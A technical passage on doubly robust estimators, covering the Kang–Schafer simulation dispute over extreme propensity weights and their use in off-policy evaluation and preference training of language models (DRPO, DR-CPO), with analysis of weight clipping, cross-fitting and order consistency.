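The last four methods are at least approximately doubly robust, and the averages within 25 groups have a cruder form of the same property. None of them beat the outcome regression on its own. But with 1,000 units, the regression's bias was 56% of its standard deviation, enough to impair tests and confidence intervals.

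The standard estimator did what the theory promises when at least one model was correct:

| Model of b | Model of y | Bias, n = 200 | RMSE, n = 200 | Bias, n = 1,000 | RMSE, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | −0.08 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.25 | 3.28 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.08 | 2.48 | −0.02 | 1.49 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |

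Even this protection holds only in large enough samples. The regression with 1/b̂ as a covariate still had an RMSE of 1,593 with 1,000 units when the outcome model was correct and the propensity model was wrong.

### How one unit can ruin the estimate

As with plain weighting, relative errors in b̂ matter more than absolute ones. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, gives the example of a true propensity score of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.001, which makes the factor b/b̂ − 1 equal to 9. An overestimate with the same absolute error, 0.019, makes the factor −0.47.

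Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) repeated the simulation in *Comment* and traced the estimator's poor performance to individual units. In one sample of 1,000 units, a unit's true weight was 38.7, but the wrong logistic model made it 17,068. This weight added 17 times the outcome model's error on that unit to the estimate, whereas the correct weight would have added about 4% of the error. With the wrong weight, overpredicting that unit's outcome by about 142 is enough to move the estimate from 210 to −2,213, the value they obtained. Removing this sample and one other from the 1,000 samples cut the variance of the standard doubly robust estimator from 6,854 to 890.

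The two models also tend to fail for the same units, those with small b. Few of these units have visible outcomes, so the outcome model has to extrapolate, and Tan points out that ordinary checks of the outcome model can't detect errors in that region. A slight misfit in the propensity model also has its largest relative effect there. The bias averages the product of the two errors, so when both are large for the same units, it is larger than either average error would suggest. Rare responses in a preference dataset have the same problem, since the reward model was trained on few of them and b is hardest to estimate for them.

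A larger sample doesn't reduce the problem, because it is more likely to contain an extreme unit. Increasing the sample from 200 units to 1,000 cuts each unit's share of the average to a fifth, but the weight in the worst case above was over 400 times too large.

The reported size of the failure is unreliable. With 1,000 units, Kang and Schafer measured a bias of −21 and an RMSE of 157 for the standard doubly robust estimator. Robins and colleagues got −14 and 84 from the same design, and Tan got −26 and 308. All three found a bias between −0.83 and −0.85 for the outcome regression. The doubly robust estimator's errors are so skewed that a thousand simulated samples are too few to estimate their mean reliably. The median absolute error is more stable. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, it was 5.32 for the doubly robust estimator and 1.15 for the regression.

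### Did the design favour regression?

Robins and colleagues objected that no one had recommended these estimators for the setting in the simulation. Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that a purely outcome-based method may be preferable when the weights vary greatly. Robins and colleagues also suspected luck or "cherry-picking" in the choice of distribution, because the wrong regression model extrapolated so well to the units with missing outcomes.

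To test this, they kept the same population and let the analyst see y only for the units whose outcomes had been missing. The table compares the two versions with 1,000 units when both models are wrong.

| Method | Bias, original | RMSE, original | Bias, reversed | RMSE, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone | −0.83 | 1.70 | 4.97 | 5.16 |
| Importance weighting, not normalised | 38.97 | 203.6 | 0.39 | 2.54 |
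| Standard doubly robust | −13.91 | 83.9 | 3.07 | 3.40 |
| Doubly robust, normalised correction | −8.03 | 13.9 | 3.04 | 3.37 |
| Regression weighted by 1/b̂ | −2.98 | 3.33 | 2.81 | 3.14 |

In the reversed version, every doubly robust estimator they tried beat the regression. Plain importance weighting went from worst to best.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, make the same point about the design without the accusation. The simulation's outcomes are missing in a region where this greatly harms weighted estimators but barely affects the regression's extrapolation. A simulation could equally well leave out the outcomes that matter most for the regression. Tan accidentally did something close to this when he replicated the study with z₃ instead of z₂ in the formula for x₄. With 1,000 units, the regression's RMSE rose to 2.67, compared with 1.46 for his own doubly robust estimator.

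In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) deny choosing the example for its result. They had set its features in advance to resemble a study of dieting and body mass among adolescents. They expected it to show the benefits of using two models and were surprised by the result. They also complain that Bang and Robins (2005) recommended certain doubly robust procedures for routine use without repeating the earlier warning.

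Their more useful reply explains the reversal. In the original version, the wrong regression's predictions are too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends, and these errors nearly cancel among the units with missing outcomes. The errors follow a similar pattern for visible and missing outcomes, so weighting the visible errors can't do much to correct them. In the reversed version, the regression's predictions for the missing outcomes are too high across the whole range.

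An analyst could have noticed this second problem using only visible outcomes, because a plot of the regression's errors against b̂ reveals a strong trend. Kang and Schafer added four terms based on b̂ to the regression, which let its predictions vary with the propensity score. The RMSE fell from 5.16 to 2.77, lower than that of any doubly robust estimator in the reversed simulation. The same change also worked on Tan's version, where the RMSE was 1.27.

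The replies undermine any claim that regression is generally better than doubly robust estimation, which Kang and Schafer say they never intended to make. But the replies don't show that the standard doubly robust estimator works well when b̂ contains extreme errors. Developers using text data should take the original simulation seriously, because reference models can understate b by much larger factors than its logistic regression did.

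### Keeping the estimate within the possible range

If outcomes can only be 0 or 1, their average cannot exceed 1. Yet a single positive outcome with an estimated probability below 1/17,000 would push the weighted average of 1,000 units above 17. Robins and colleagues show that for such outcomes no unbiased estimator is certain to stay between 0 and 1. They would give up unbiasedness when weights vary greatly.

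They describe two ways to keep the estimate in range while preserving double robustness. The first is to fit the outcome model so that its weighted errors on the visible outcomes sum to zero, which can be done by weighting the regression by 1/b̂. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is an average of predictions, which stays in range if the predictions do. A logistic model keeps them between 0 and 1. The second is to adjust b̂ until the weighted average prediction among units with visible outcomes equals the average prediction for all units. The estimate is then a self-normalised average of real outcomes.

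Using 1/b̂ as a covariate also makes the weighted errors sum to zero, but a linear model's predictions are unbounded. In a typical sample, the largest value of 1/b̂ was 80 among units with visible outcomes and 1,800 among the others, so the regression extrapolated far beyond its data. This explains the enormous errors in the simulation.

As another remedy, Tsiatis and Davidian suggest using the outcome model alone where b̂ falls below a threshold and the doubly robust formula everywhere else. This removes the extreme weights, but the outcome model then has to be accurate where there is the least data. In the three-response example, dropping the correction for C gives an estimate of 0.493, further from the true 0.59 than the direct method's 0.51.

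A better propensity model can help more than a different formula. In *Comment*, Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007) replaced the logistic regression with a boosted model, which combines many simple step functions and keeps estimated propensities away from 0 and 1 at the edges of the data. With only the transformed covariates, this reduced the standard doubly robust estimator's RMSE from 51 times that of the outcome regression to 0.9 times. Kang and Schafer replied that a fair comparison would let the analyst improve the outcome model too.

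### What later methods can and can't repair

Flexible models are now common for both parts of the estimator. *Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026) compares the standard doubly robust estimator with two newer methods, targeted maximum likelihood and double machine learning. Targeted maximum likelihood adjusts the outcome model's predictions before averaging them, and double machine learning combines the standard correction with cross-fitting. All three rely on the same equation, and their remaining bias is at most on the order of the product of the two models' errors. In a study of smoking and weight with good overlap, Karim's six estimates ranged only from 3.32 to 3.39 kg.

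Ordinary confidence intervals work only if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, as it does when each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01, so two models with errors of 0.1 each can produce a bias as large as the sampling error. The error of a reference model trained elsewhere stays fixed as n grows, so the bias then falls only as fast as the outcome model's error.

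Getting one model right also doesn't guarantee a correct standard error. *Why Is the Double-Robust Estimator for Causal Inference* (2025) explains that the usual variance estimate is consistent only if both models are consistent. A newer estimator in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) can give valid intervals under the paper's conditions when one model is inconsistent, but it doesn't cover the case in which both are.

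*It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) proves that, for a binary treatment in a partially linear model, no method has a better worst-case rate than double machine learning if the analyst knows only bounds on the errors of the two fitted models. A better rate requires further assumptions, such as smoothness.

An analyst can at least look for signs that a model is wrong. Robins and colleagues propose fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then computing the estimate for every pair. If a propensity model is right, the estimates that use it should agree in large samples, whichever outcome model they use. In the three-response example, the mistaken b̂ gives 0.693 with the outcome model and 1.014 when predictions of zero replace it, so b̂ must be wrong. With the true b, both estimates are 0.59. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because highly variable weights make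 real differences hard to detect.

No choice of estimator makes up for missing overlap. Karim found that the three methods gave sharply different estimates on a job-training dataset where treated and untreated people had little in common, and recommends checking overlap before choosing among them. In the bias formula, b/b̂ − 1 equals −1 wherever b is zero and b̂ is positive, so the correction removes none of the outcome model's error. If top-p truncation removes C from the log, the doubly robust estimate is about 0.49 however accurately the analyst models the remaining responses.

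## A doubly robust estimate of how often one policy beats another

The doubly robust estimators described so far need a numerical reward for each logged response. A preference label compares two responses, so it can't serve as the reward for either one. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from b. They prove that their doubly robust estimator approaches the true probability if either the preference model or b̂ is correct. This guarantee requires a condition they don't state, and weight clipping appears to weaken the guarantee in their experiment.

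### The win rate and three ways to estimate it

Let g(y, y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′ for a given prompt. The win rate of π over b is

p(π) = Σ π(y) · b(y′) · g(y, y′),

summed over pairs of responses and averaged over prompts. The definition doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it also covers judges with cyclic preferences.

The opponent, b, is whatever process generated the data. In UltraFeedback it is a mixture of 17 models, so a 60% win rate there means something different from 60% on TL;DR. Win rates against b also don't determine which of two candidate policies would win head to head, because with cyclic preferences the one that beats b more often could still lose to the other. Estimating a head-to-head result requires a second importance weight, for the opponent (see the formulas in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*,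 Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and errors in the two weights then multiply.

Each record holds two independent draws from b, Y₁ and Y₂, and a label Z that is 1 if the judge prefers Y₁ and 0 otherwise. Write w(y) for π(y)/b̂(y) and ĝ for the preference model. Each estimator averages a formula over the records. For the direct method it is

½ Σ π(y) · [ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)].

In practice, the analyst samples a few responses from π and uses the preference model to estimate the probability that each would be preferred to each of the two logged responses. The direct method doesn't use b̂ because the responses it compares against come from the log.

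Importance weighting uses the labels themselves:

½ [w(Y₁) · Z + w(Y₂) · (1 − Z)].

Only the winner's weight counts, so the estimate is high when responses typical of π tend to win.

The doubly robust estimator adds a correction to the direct method:

½ [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

The second bracket is the preference model's error on the logged pair. The correction raises the estimate if the response with the larger weight did better than the model predicted, and lowers it if that response did worse. A pair with equal weights adds nothing to the correction.

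In the three-response example, with Bradley-Terry labels, π's true win rate is 0.559. Suppose ĝ is also a Bradley-Terry model but uses the previous section's mistaken rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows what each estimator converges to.

| Denominator | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| True b (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| b̂ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.530 | 0.883 | 0.588 |
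| b̂ = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.530 | 0.425 | 0.544 |

The results follow the same pattern as those for numerical rewards. With the b̂ that halves C's probability, the correction overshoots, leaving an error about as large as the direct method's but in the opposite direction. With the true b and 10,000 pairs, the doubly robust estimator has a standard error of 0.0047, compared with 0.0074 for importance weighting.

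### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 in the paper by Xu and colleagues gives the doubly robust estimator's mean squared error with n pairs as

efficiency bound + O(e_g/n) + O(e_b/n) + O(e_b² · e_g²).

Here e_g is the root-mean-square error of ĝ on pairs drawn from b, and e_b is the root-mean-square value of b̂/b − 1 on responses drawn from b. The efficiency bound is the variance of the doubly robust formula when both models are exactly right, divided by n.

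The two middle terms are extra variance from model errors, and they vanish as n grows even if both models stay wrong. The last term is the squared bias, which more data don't reduce. It is zero if either model is exactly right, which is the double robustness result. If both errors shrink as the data grow and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimator also reaches the efficiency bound in large samples.

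Knowing b would lower this bound, unlike those in the earlier sections, because b is both the sampler and the opponent. The analyst could then average over all the responses b could give instead of the two in each record. In the example, this would reduce the variance by only about half a percent.

The theorem assumes that π/b and π/b̂ are at most some constant W, but its simple form omits W. In the proof, W^1.5 multiplies the two middle terms and W² multiplies the last one. For W = 100, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000. A reference error of 0.1 and a preference error of 0.01 then allow a bias of up to 0.1, the difference between winning 50% and 60% of the time.

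The hidden factor matters most when b̂ is too small. Underestimating b does more damage than overestimating it, as it did with numerical rewards, yet b̂/b − 1 is only −0.9 when b̂ is a tenth of b everywhere that matters, compared with 9 when b̂ is ten times b. The theorem accounts for this damage through W rather than e_b, so a small e_b gives little assurance of accuracy unless the weights are also limited.

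### Why the models need separate data

The proof assumes that b̂ and ĝ are fixed before the analyst looks at the log. This matters because if ĝ is a large preference model that has memorised every label in the log, Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂) is zero for every record, so the correction disappears and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct one. The model may still be badly wrong about new responses from π, but the log contains no evidence of those errors.

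Milder overfitting also causes trouble. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) constructs a model whose prediction for each record is shifted slightly towards that record's own outcome. The shift shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so the model is excellent by ordinary standards. But the shifts all go in the same direction relative to the noise, so the bias grows without limit compared with the standard error.

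Their remedy is cross-fitting. The analyst divides the log into K parts, fits both models on all but one part, and computes the estimate on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the K results. In their simulation this removed the bias without noticeably increasing the spread. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five parts usually worked better than two, probably because each fit then uses more of the data. With preference data, all pairs that share a prompt should go into the same part, since otherwise some of the same responses could appear in both the fitting and the evaluation data.

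The earlier finding that b̂ should be fitted on the log it will weight applies to plain importance weighting, which benefits because b̂ then corrects for chance variation in that sample. The doubly robust formula already removes most of that variation by subtracting ĝ's prediction, so fitting b̂ on the same log helps it little, and with flexible models the harm from overfitting can outweigh the benefit.

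Models trained on other data meet the independence condition without cross-fitting. Xu and colleagues assume models of this kind, and call the condition mild because cross-fitting can preserve independence when none are available. But the errors of outside models don't shrink as the log grows.

### A condition on the order of the responses

Even with the true b, the doubly robust estimator is right only if the preference model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair, ĝ(y, y′) and ĝ(y′, y), add up to one on average. Double robustness would require it to be right for any preference model in this case. The calculation below is not in the paper.

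Weighting by w(Y₁) makes Y₁ count as a draw from π and leaves Y₂ as a draw from b. Weighting by w(Y₂) does the reverse. With y drawn from π and y′ from b, the expected correction is therefore

½ E[g(y, y′) − ĝ(y, y′)] − ½ E[g(y′, y) − ĝ(y′, y)].

The judge's own probabilities satisfy g(y′, y) = 1 − g(y, y′). Using this and adding the direct method's average, E[ĝ(y, y′)], gives

p(π) + ½ E[ĝ(y, y′) + ĝ(y′, y) − 1].

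A Bradley-Terry model always meets the condition, because it computes both probabilities from the same difference in rewards. A language model that reads two responses and picks one may not meet it. If such a judge adds 0.05 to the probability of whichever response comes first, the doubly robust estimate in the example converges to 0.609 instead of 0.559, even with the true b.

The correction doesn't remove this error because it multiplies ĝ's mistake by the difference between two weights. Both weights average 1, so their difference averages zero, and a constant mistake adds nothing to the correction on average. Setting ĝ to zero gives a quick check. Xu and colleagues write that this turns their estimator into importance weighting. But with the true b, their estimator then averages p(π) − ½, while importance weighting averages p(π).

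Their proof relies on the condition where they split the estimator's error into three parts and state that the part due to ĝ alone has zero mean. This holds for order-consistent models but fails for some others.

Adding each pair to the data a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed is not enough by itself, because the formula has the same bias on the swapped pairs. The correction also has to change, so that each ordered pair uses only the weight of its first response. Averaging over both orders gives

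½ {Σ π(y) · [ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)] + w(Y₁) · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)] + w(Y₂) · [1 − Z − ĝ(Y₂, Y₁)]}.

With the true b, this estimator is unbiased for any ĝ. The constant error of 0.05 is now multiplied by weights that average 1, so the correction removes it completely. If ĝ is order-consistent, the formula is identical to the original. Xu and colleagues use swapped pairs with a one-sided correction in their training code, although they present it as a simplification.

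An analyst can correct the preference model instead of the estimator, by replacing ĝ(y, y′) with the average of ĝ(y, y′) and 1 − ĝ(y′, y). This takes two judge queries per comparison, but it also removes the position effect from the direct method.

### A test on film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on a task where they knew both the sampler and the judge. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on 25,000 IMDb film reviews and used it as b. The model generated two completions from the first five words of a review. The judge was a sentiment classifier, and the reward was the log-odds that a completion was positive. They sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry model.

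The target policy was the same model after DPO training on these labels. Comparing one completion from each policy on 25,000 test prompts gave a true win rate of 0.681.

They then tried combinations of correct and incorrect versions of the two auxiliary models. The correct b̂ was the fine-tuned model that wrote the completions, and the incorrect one was the same model before fine-tuning. The correct ĝ was the judge itself, and the incorrect one returned a random number between 0 and 1. For the direct part, they drew eight responses from π for each prompt. They capped the importance weights at 100 with the correct b̂ and at 40 with the incorrect one.

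Over 500 simulations, the results broadly matched the theory. When both models were wrong, the mean squared error was far higher than when at least one was right, and it barely improved beyond 800 pairs. When both were right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

They also ran the test with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
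|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

When both models are correct, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it should. When only the reference model is wrong, the error starts much higher but falls at about the same rate. When only the preference model is wrong, the error falls by a third between 500 and 3,000 pairs, and by then has nearly stopped falling. The typical error at 3,000 pairs is still about 0.13, which is large for a quantity that mostly matters between 0.5 and 1.

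The case with a wrong reference also shows that the correction can increase the error. When ĝ is the judge itself, the direct method has no bias, and its mean squared error at 3,000 pairs would be below 0.0001. Adding a correction with bad weights raised it to 0.0084. The weights were evidently large, because an error of that size requires a root-mean-square difference of at least 20 between the two weights in a pair, even though the weights were capped at 40.

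The random preference model is wrong in an unusual way. Its predictions average one half in either order, so it meets the order condition on average, and the experiment couldn't have revealed the problem that arises when a model violates that condition. Real preference models also tend to make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers. The experiment doesn't test cross-fitting either, because neither auxiliary model was fitted to the evaluation pairs.

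### Why the error stops falling

The theorem implies that the error will keep falling towards zero if b̂ is correct. It doesn't, possibly because of clipping or because the log is missing rare responses with very large weights.

We can separate these explanations because the weights are clipped at 100. Correct weights average 1, so their average square after clipping is at most 100. With the random ĝ, this limits the variance of the estimate to about 16.7/n, or 0.0056 at 3,000 pairs. The observed mean squared error was 0.0166, so at least 0.011 of it must be squared bias, which means a bias of at least 0.10. Rare responses that happen to be missing from some logs can't explain this bias, because they add variance to a clipped estimate without changing its expected value.

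So if the fine-tuned model's probabilities are those that generated the data, clipping causes most of the remaining error. The main alternative explanation is a difference in sampling settings, since Xu and colleagues don't report the temperature or any truncation for these completions.

A bias of 0.10 implies heavy clipping. The random ĝ predicts one half for everything, so the correction must make up the whole difference between one half and the true win rate. A response that always wins contributes half its probability under π to that difference, and other responses contribute less. The cap must therefore have removed the equivalent of at least a fifth of π's probability, which is plausible for a policy trained with DPO for three epochs.

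Clipping a weight is the same as enlarging its denominator, using π/τ in place of b wherever π/b exceeds the cap τ. With a fixed cap, even the right reference therefore becomes wrong for the responses that π favours most, and the guarantee no longer holds when only b̂ is right. It still holds when ĝ is right, because the errors of ĝ on the logged pairs then average zero under any weights. This fits the table, where the error levels off only in the two rows with a wrong preference model.

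Removing the cap would restore the theoretical guarantee, but it might not improve the estimate. Suppose that a quarter of π's probability lies on responses with weights near 1,000. A log of 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 responses, would contain 1.5 such responses on average. If the weights were near 100,000, more than 98% of such logs would contain none. The unclipped estimate would then usually be about as wrong as the clipped one, and in the remaining logs a single pair could shift it by as much as 17. The estimator would still be unbiased, but its error would vanish only with far more data than anyone had collected.

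Clipping therefore breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, and missing responses make its conclusion irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. The size of the weights determines which of these would limit an unclipped estimate. Raising the cap as the logged dataset grows would eventually remove the clipping bias, but the √n rule gives a cap of only 55 for 3,000 pairs, which is lower than the one used here.

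The share of weights above the cap and the average weight before clipping would settle much of this. Karim recommends always reporting the truncation rule and how many records fall outside it. A cap of 40 affected none of the 1,566 people in the study of smoking and weight, but the same cap evidently affected many pairs in the film reviews.

### Correct weights without a cap

Schweisthal and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because their weights are correct on average and need no clipping. They evaluate best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model picks the best of N responses from b. The importance weight of a response then depends only on how its score ranks among fresh samples from b, and it can't exceed N. If the response scores above 90% of them and N is 16, for example, its weight is 16 × 0.9^15, or about 3.3. The analyst needs samples from b but not its probabilities, so the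 weights don't depend on an estimate b̂.

They extend the method to win rates with a correction that uses only the first response's weight, so it doesn't need the order condition. But the correction requires that the responses be independent and that the first come from the model that supplies the N candidates. UltraFeedback's pairs don't meet this requirement.

Their main experiments used the correctness of answers to school mathematics problems instead of preferences. They stored 512 responses for each of 3,973 problems, which let them compute the true value almost exactly, and then revealed the result of one response per problem. The table gives the range at N = 256 over six combinations of language model and scoring model, with 500 repetitions for each combination.

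| Estimator | Size of bias | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.013–0.097 | 0.013–0.097 | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 0.001–0.010 | 0.156–0.198 | 92–95% |
| Doubly robust | 0.002–0.008 | 0.040–0.102 | 75–90% |

The outcome model was wrong here too, as the direct method's bias shows. But the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias with correct, unclipped weights, while its bias in the film review experiment was at least 0.10. This supports clipping as the explanation for the plateau.

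The doubly robust correction increased the variance. At N = 256 the weights were so uneven that the 3,973 problems carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. In all six combinations, the doubly robust estimate had a larger root-mean-square error than the biased direct method. Its confidence intervals were also too narrow, probably because the estimated variance is too low when the log contains few of the responses that would get large weights. An analyst could not detect this problem from the interval alone, but could detect it from the effective sample size, which depends only on the weights.

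## Training language models with doubly robust objectives

A developer can use an estimate of a policy's value as a training objective by adjusting the policy π to raise the estimate. Doubly robust objectives of this kind exist for texts with a single rating and for preference pairs.

### Texts with one rating each

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses data in which each text has one numerical outcome, such as a rating or a count of upvotes. The main problem it addresses is confounding. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to write hateful text. Assigning texts to readers at random, as crowdsourcing platforms do, prevents this confounding.

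Their first method, causal preference optimization (CPO), maximises the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model r̂ and m new texts ỹ from a fixed language model f:

(1/n) Σ [π(yᵢ)/b(yᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [π(ỹⱼ)/f(ỹⱼ)] · r̂(ỹⱼ).

The second sum is the direct method. Reweighting texts from f avoids generating new ones every time π changes, but it requires overlap between π and f as well as between π and b. Lin and colleagues show that DR-CPO has lower variance than CPO if m is much larger than n and the outcome model predicts well enough.

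Lin and colleagues treat b as known because the experimenter assigned the texts. If each reader gets a text drawn uniformly from a corpus of N texts, each text has probability 1/N. That is the correct assignment probability, but it is a poor denominator for training. If every text in the corpus appears once in the log, the CPO estimate becomes Σ π(yᵢ) · rᵢ, so any probability π puts on texts outside the corpus adds nothing to the estimate. With positive ratings, the policy that maximises the estimate always repeats the highest-rated text. A language model that writes new text violates the overlap condition almost everywhere, though Lin and colleagues expect the condition to matter little in practice.

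In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replace 1/N with b̂, the probability from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the logged texts. They justify this as a correction for chance variation in the sample. The replacement also gives texts outside the corpus some probability, which may matter more. But the unbiasedness theorem for DR-CPO requires either b̂ or the outcome model to be correct, and they say that randomised data always satisfy the condition on b̂. A fitted language model satisfies that condition only if it matches the process that produced the texts. In one dataset, people wrote the texts as posts on Reddit and Gab, and in the other, a program made them by joining randomly chosen passages about the Hong Kong democracy protests.

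They trained Llama 2 7B on both datasets, aiming for less hateful text on the first and more persuasive text on the second. GPT-4 then compared the methods' outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rate of the method named first, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points.

| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning only | 51.7% | 52.8% |
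| CPO against the direct method | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning only | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| DR-CPO against the direct method | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

The effects are small, and adding the outcome model made the Hong Kong results worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that those outcomes were hard to predict. Their human judges also showed little agreement about which Hong Kong text was more persuasive, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

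To test double robustness, they trained the outcome model on Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed. This hurt the direct method: the version trained on the original ratings won 54.6% of comparisons with the reversed one. But it improved DR-CPO, whose original version won only 45.6%. Double robustness could explain why the reversal didn't hurt DR-CPO, but not why it helped.

Lin and colleagues don't explain this result. The texts from f may have had too little influence. The outcome model was a linear regression, so reversing the ratings also reversed its predictions. With the ordinary model, the correction uses rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ), which averages about zero, so most of the training signal comes from the texts from f. With the reversed model, the correction uses rᵢ + r̂(yᵢ), which averages about twice the rating. If the texts from f can't balance this, DR-CPO with the reversed model behaves like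 a stronger version of CPO, and CPO did beat DR-CPO on this dataset.

### A training step in DRPO

Lin and colleagues leave paired responses to future work. Xu and colleagues cover them with doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), which maximises

p̂(π) − β · KL(π ‖ b̂),

where p̂(π) is their doubly robust estimate of how often π beats b. The training code includes each logged pair in both orders. For a prompt x with logged responses Y₁ and Y₂ and a label Z, one step works as follows:

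1. Sample a few new responses from the current π, three per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue.
2. Use the preference model ĝ to estimate the probability that each new response beats Y₂, and raise the new response's log-probability in proportion.
3. Compute the residual Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂) and multiply it by the weight π(Y₁)/b̂(Y₁). Raise the log-probability of Y₁ in proportion to the result, or lower it if the result is negative.
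4. Estimate the divergence from b̂ on the new responses and penalise it.

Suppose ĝ gives Y₁ a 70% chance of winning. If Y₁ wins, the residual is 0.3 and training makes Y₁ somewhat more likely. If it loses, the residual is −0.7 and a larger update makes Y₁ less likely. When ĝ is right, these updates cancel on average and only the new responses guide training.

In their conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, Xu and colleagues note that b̂ is usually a pretrained or SFT model. In the summarization experiments, π also starts from the reference, so every weight starts at 1 regardless of how the data were generated, as in IS-DPO. In DRPO, though, a correct preference model would make this harmless.

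### What the regret bounds require

Theorem 5 limits how far the trained policy's win rate against b can fall below the best in its class. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. The shortfall is at most

O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_b · e_g ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class, n is the number of pairs, and e_b and e_g are the errors of b̂ and ĝ from the previous section. The trained policy has the highest penalised estimate, so it can be worse than the best policy only to the extent that the estimates are wrong or the penalty favours it. If β shrinks to zero as the data grow, the shortfall vanishes when either model is right.

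Theorem 7 adds the Bradley-Terry assumption and measures the shortfall in expected reward. With e_r for the reward model's error, the bounds are

- DRPO: O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_b · e_r )
- PPO: O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r )

PPO generates its own responses, so it needs no estimate of b, but it depends fully on the reward model. DRPO's error depends on the product of the reward model's error and the reference policy's error. If both of these shrink more slowly than 1/√n, DRPO's error shrinks faster than PPO's. The error of a reference policy trained elsewhere doesn't shrink as n grows, so DRPO can then improve on PPO only by a constant factor.

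Like the theorem on evaluation, these formulas leave out W, the upper limit on the weights, which must now hold for every policy in the class. In the proofs, W multiplies the last term for DRPO and √W multiplies it for PPO, so the term is smaller for DRPO only if e_b is below 1/√W, or 0.1 when W is 100. W also multiplies DRPO's √(v/n) term but not PPO's.

This restriction is severe for long responses. With the 64,709 comparisons used to train the TL;DR reward models, W/√n exceeds 1 once W passes 254. Theorem 5 then allows a shortfall of 100 percentage points, even if v and the other constants are 1. For a 128-token response, the longest allowed in the experiments, W stays below 254 only if the token ratios average less than 1.044. If b gave each token of a 50-token summary a probability of one half, a policy that always produced that summary would require W to be at least 2^50, or about 10^15.

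The β term also has a hidden factor, the logarithm of W. At W = 254 and the β of 0.04 that Xu and colleagues used, the term is about 0.22, or 22 percentage points of win rate. A smaller β would reduce this term but also let π move further from the data, where the weights are larger.

### What changes in the implementation

The training code limits each weight to between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.04 and 2.5. This range is narrow for whole responses, although they call it "fairly casual (and wide)". A 50-token summary reaches the upper limit when its tokens are on average about 1.9% more likely under π than under b̂, and the lower limit when they are about 6% less likely.

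The code also treats the clipped weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without clipping, this changes nothing, because the gradient of π/b̂ equals π/b̂ times the gradient of log π. With clipping, a response whose weight is outside the range still affects training. If π has become a million times less likely than b̂ to write a response, the response keeps a weight of 0.04, which is 40,000 times the unclipped value.

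As in the film review test, clipping adds no bias if ĝ is right, but some of the error in ĝ remains if only b̂ is right.

In the three-response example, C beats a response from b 61.0% of the time, but the preference model with mistaken rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 predicts 55.2%. When π gives C a probability of 0.5, C's correct weight is 5, and a correction using that weight would recover the true 61.0%. Clipping the weight at 2.5 recovers only half the difference and gives 58.1%.

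Clipping also limits the influence of a bad reference, because replacing one b̂ with another can change a weight by a factor of at most 62.5. This makes training less sensitive to b̂, but it does not make the estimate correct. The theorems cover only unclipped weights.

The KL penalty depends on b̂ even when the preference model is perfect. In that case, the policy that maximises the DRPO objective is proportional to b̂(y) · exp(s(y)/β), where s(y) is the probability that y beats a response from b. An error in b̂ therefore shifts the optimum just as it does for DPO. At β = 0.04, if the reference understates a response's probability by a factor of e^19, the response would have to win 76 percentage points more often to offset the error.

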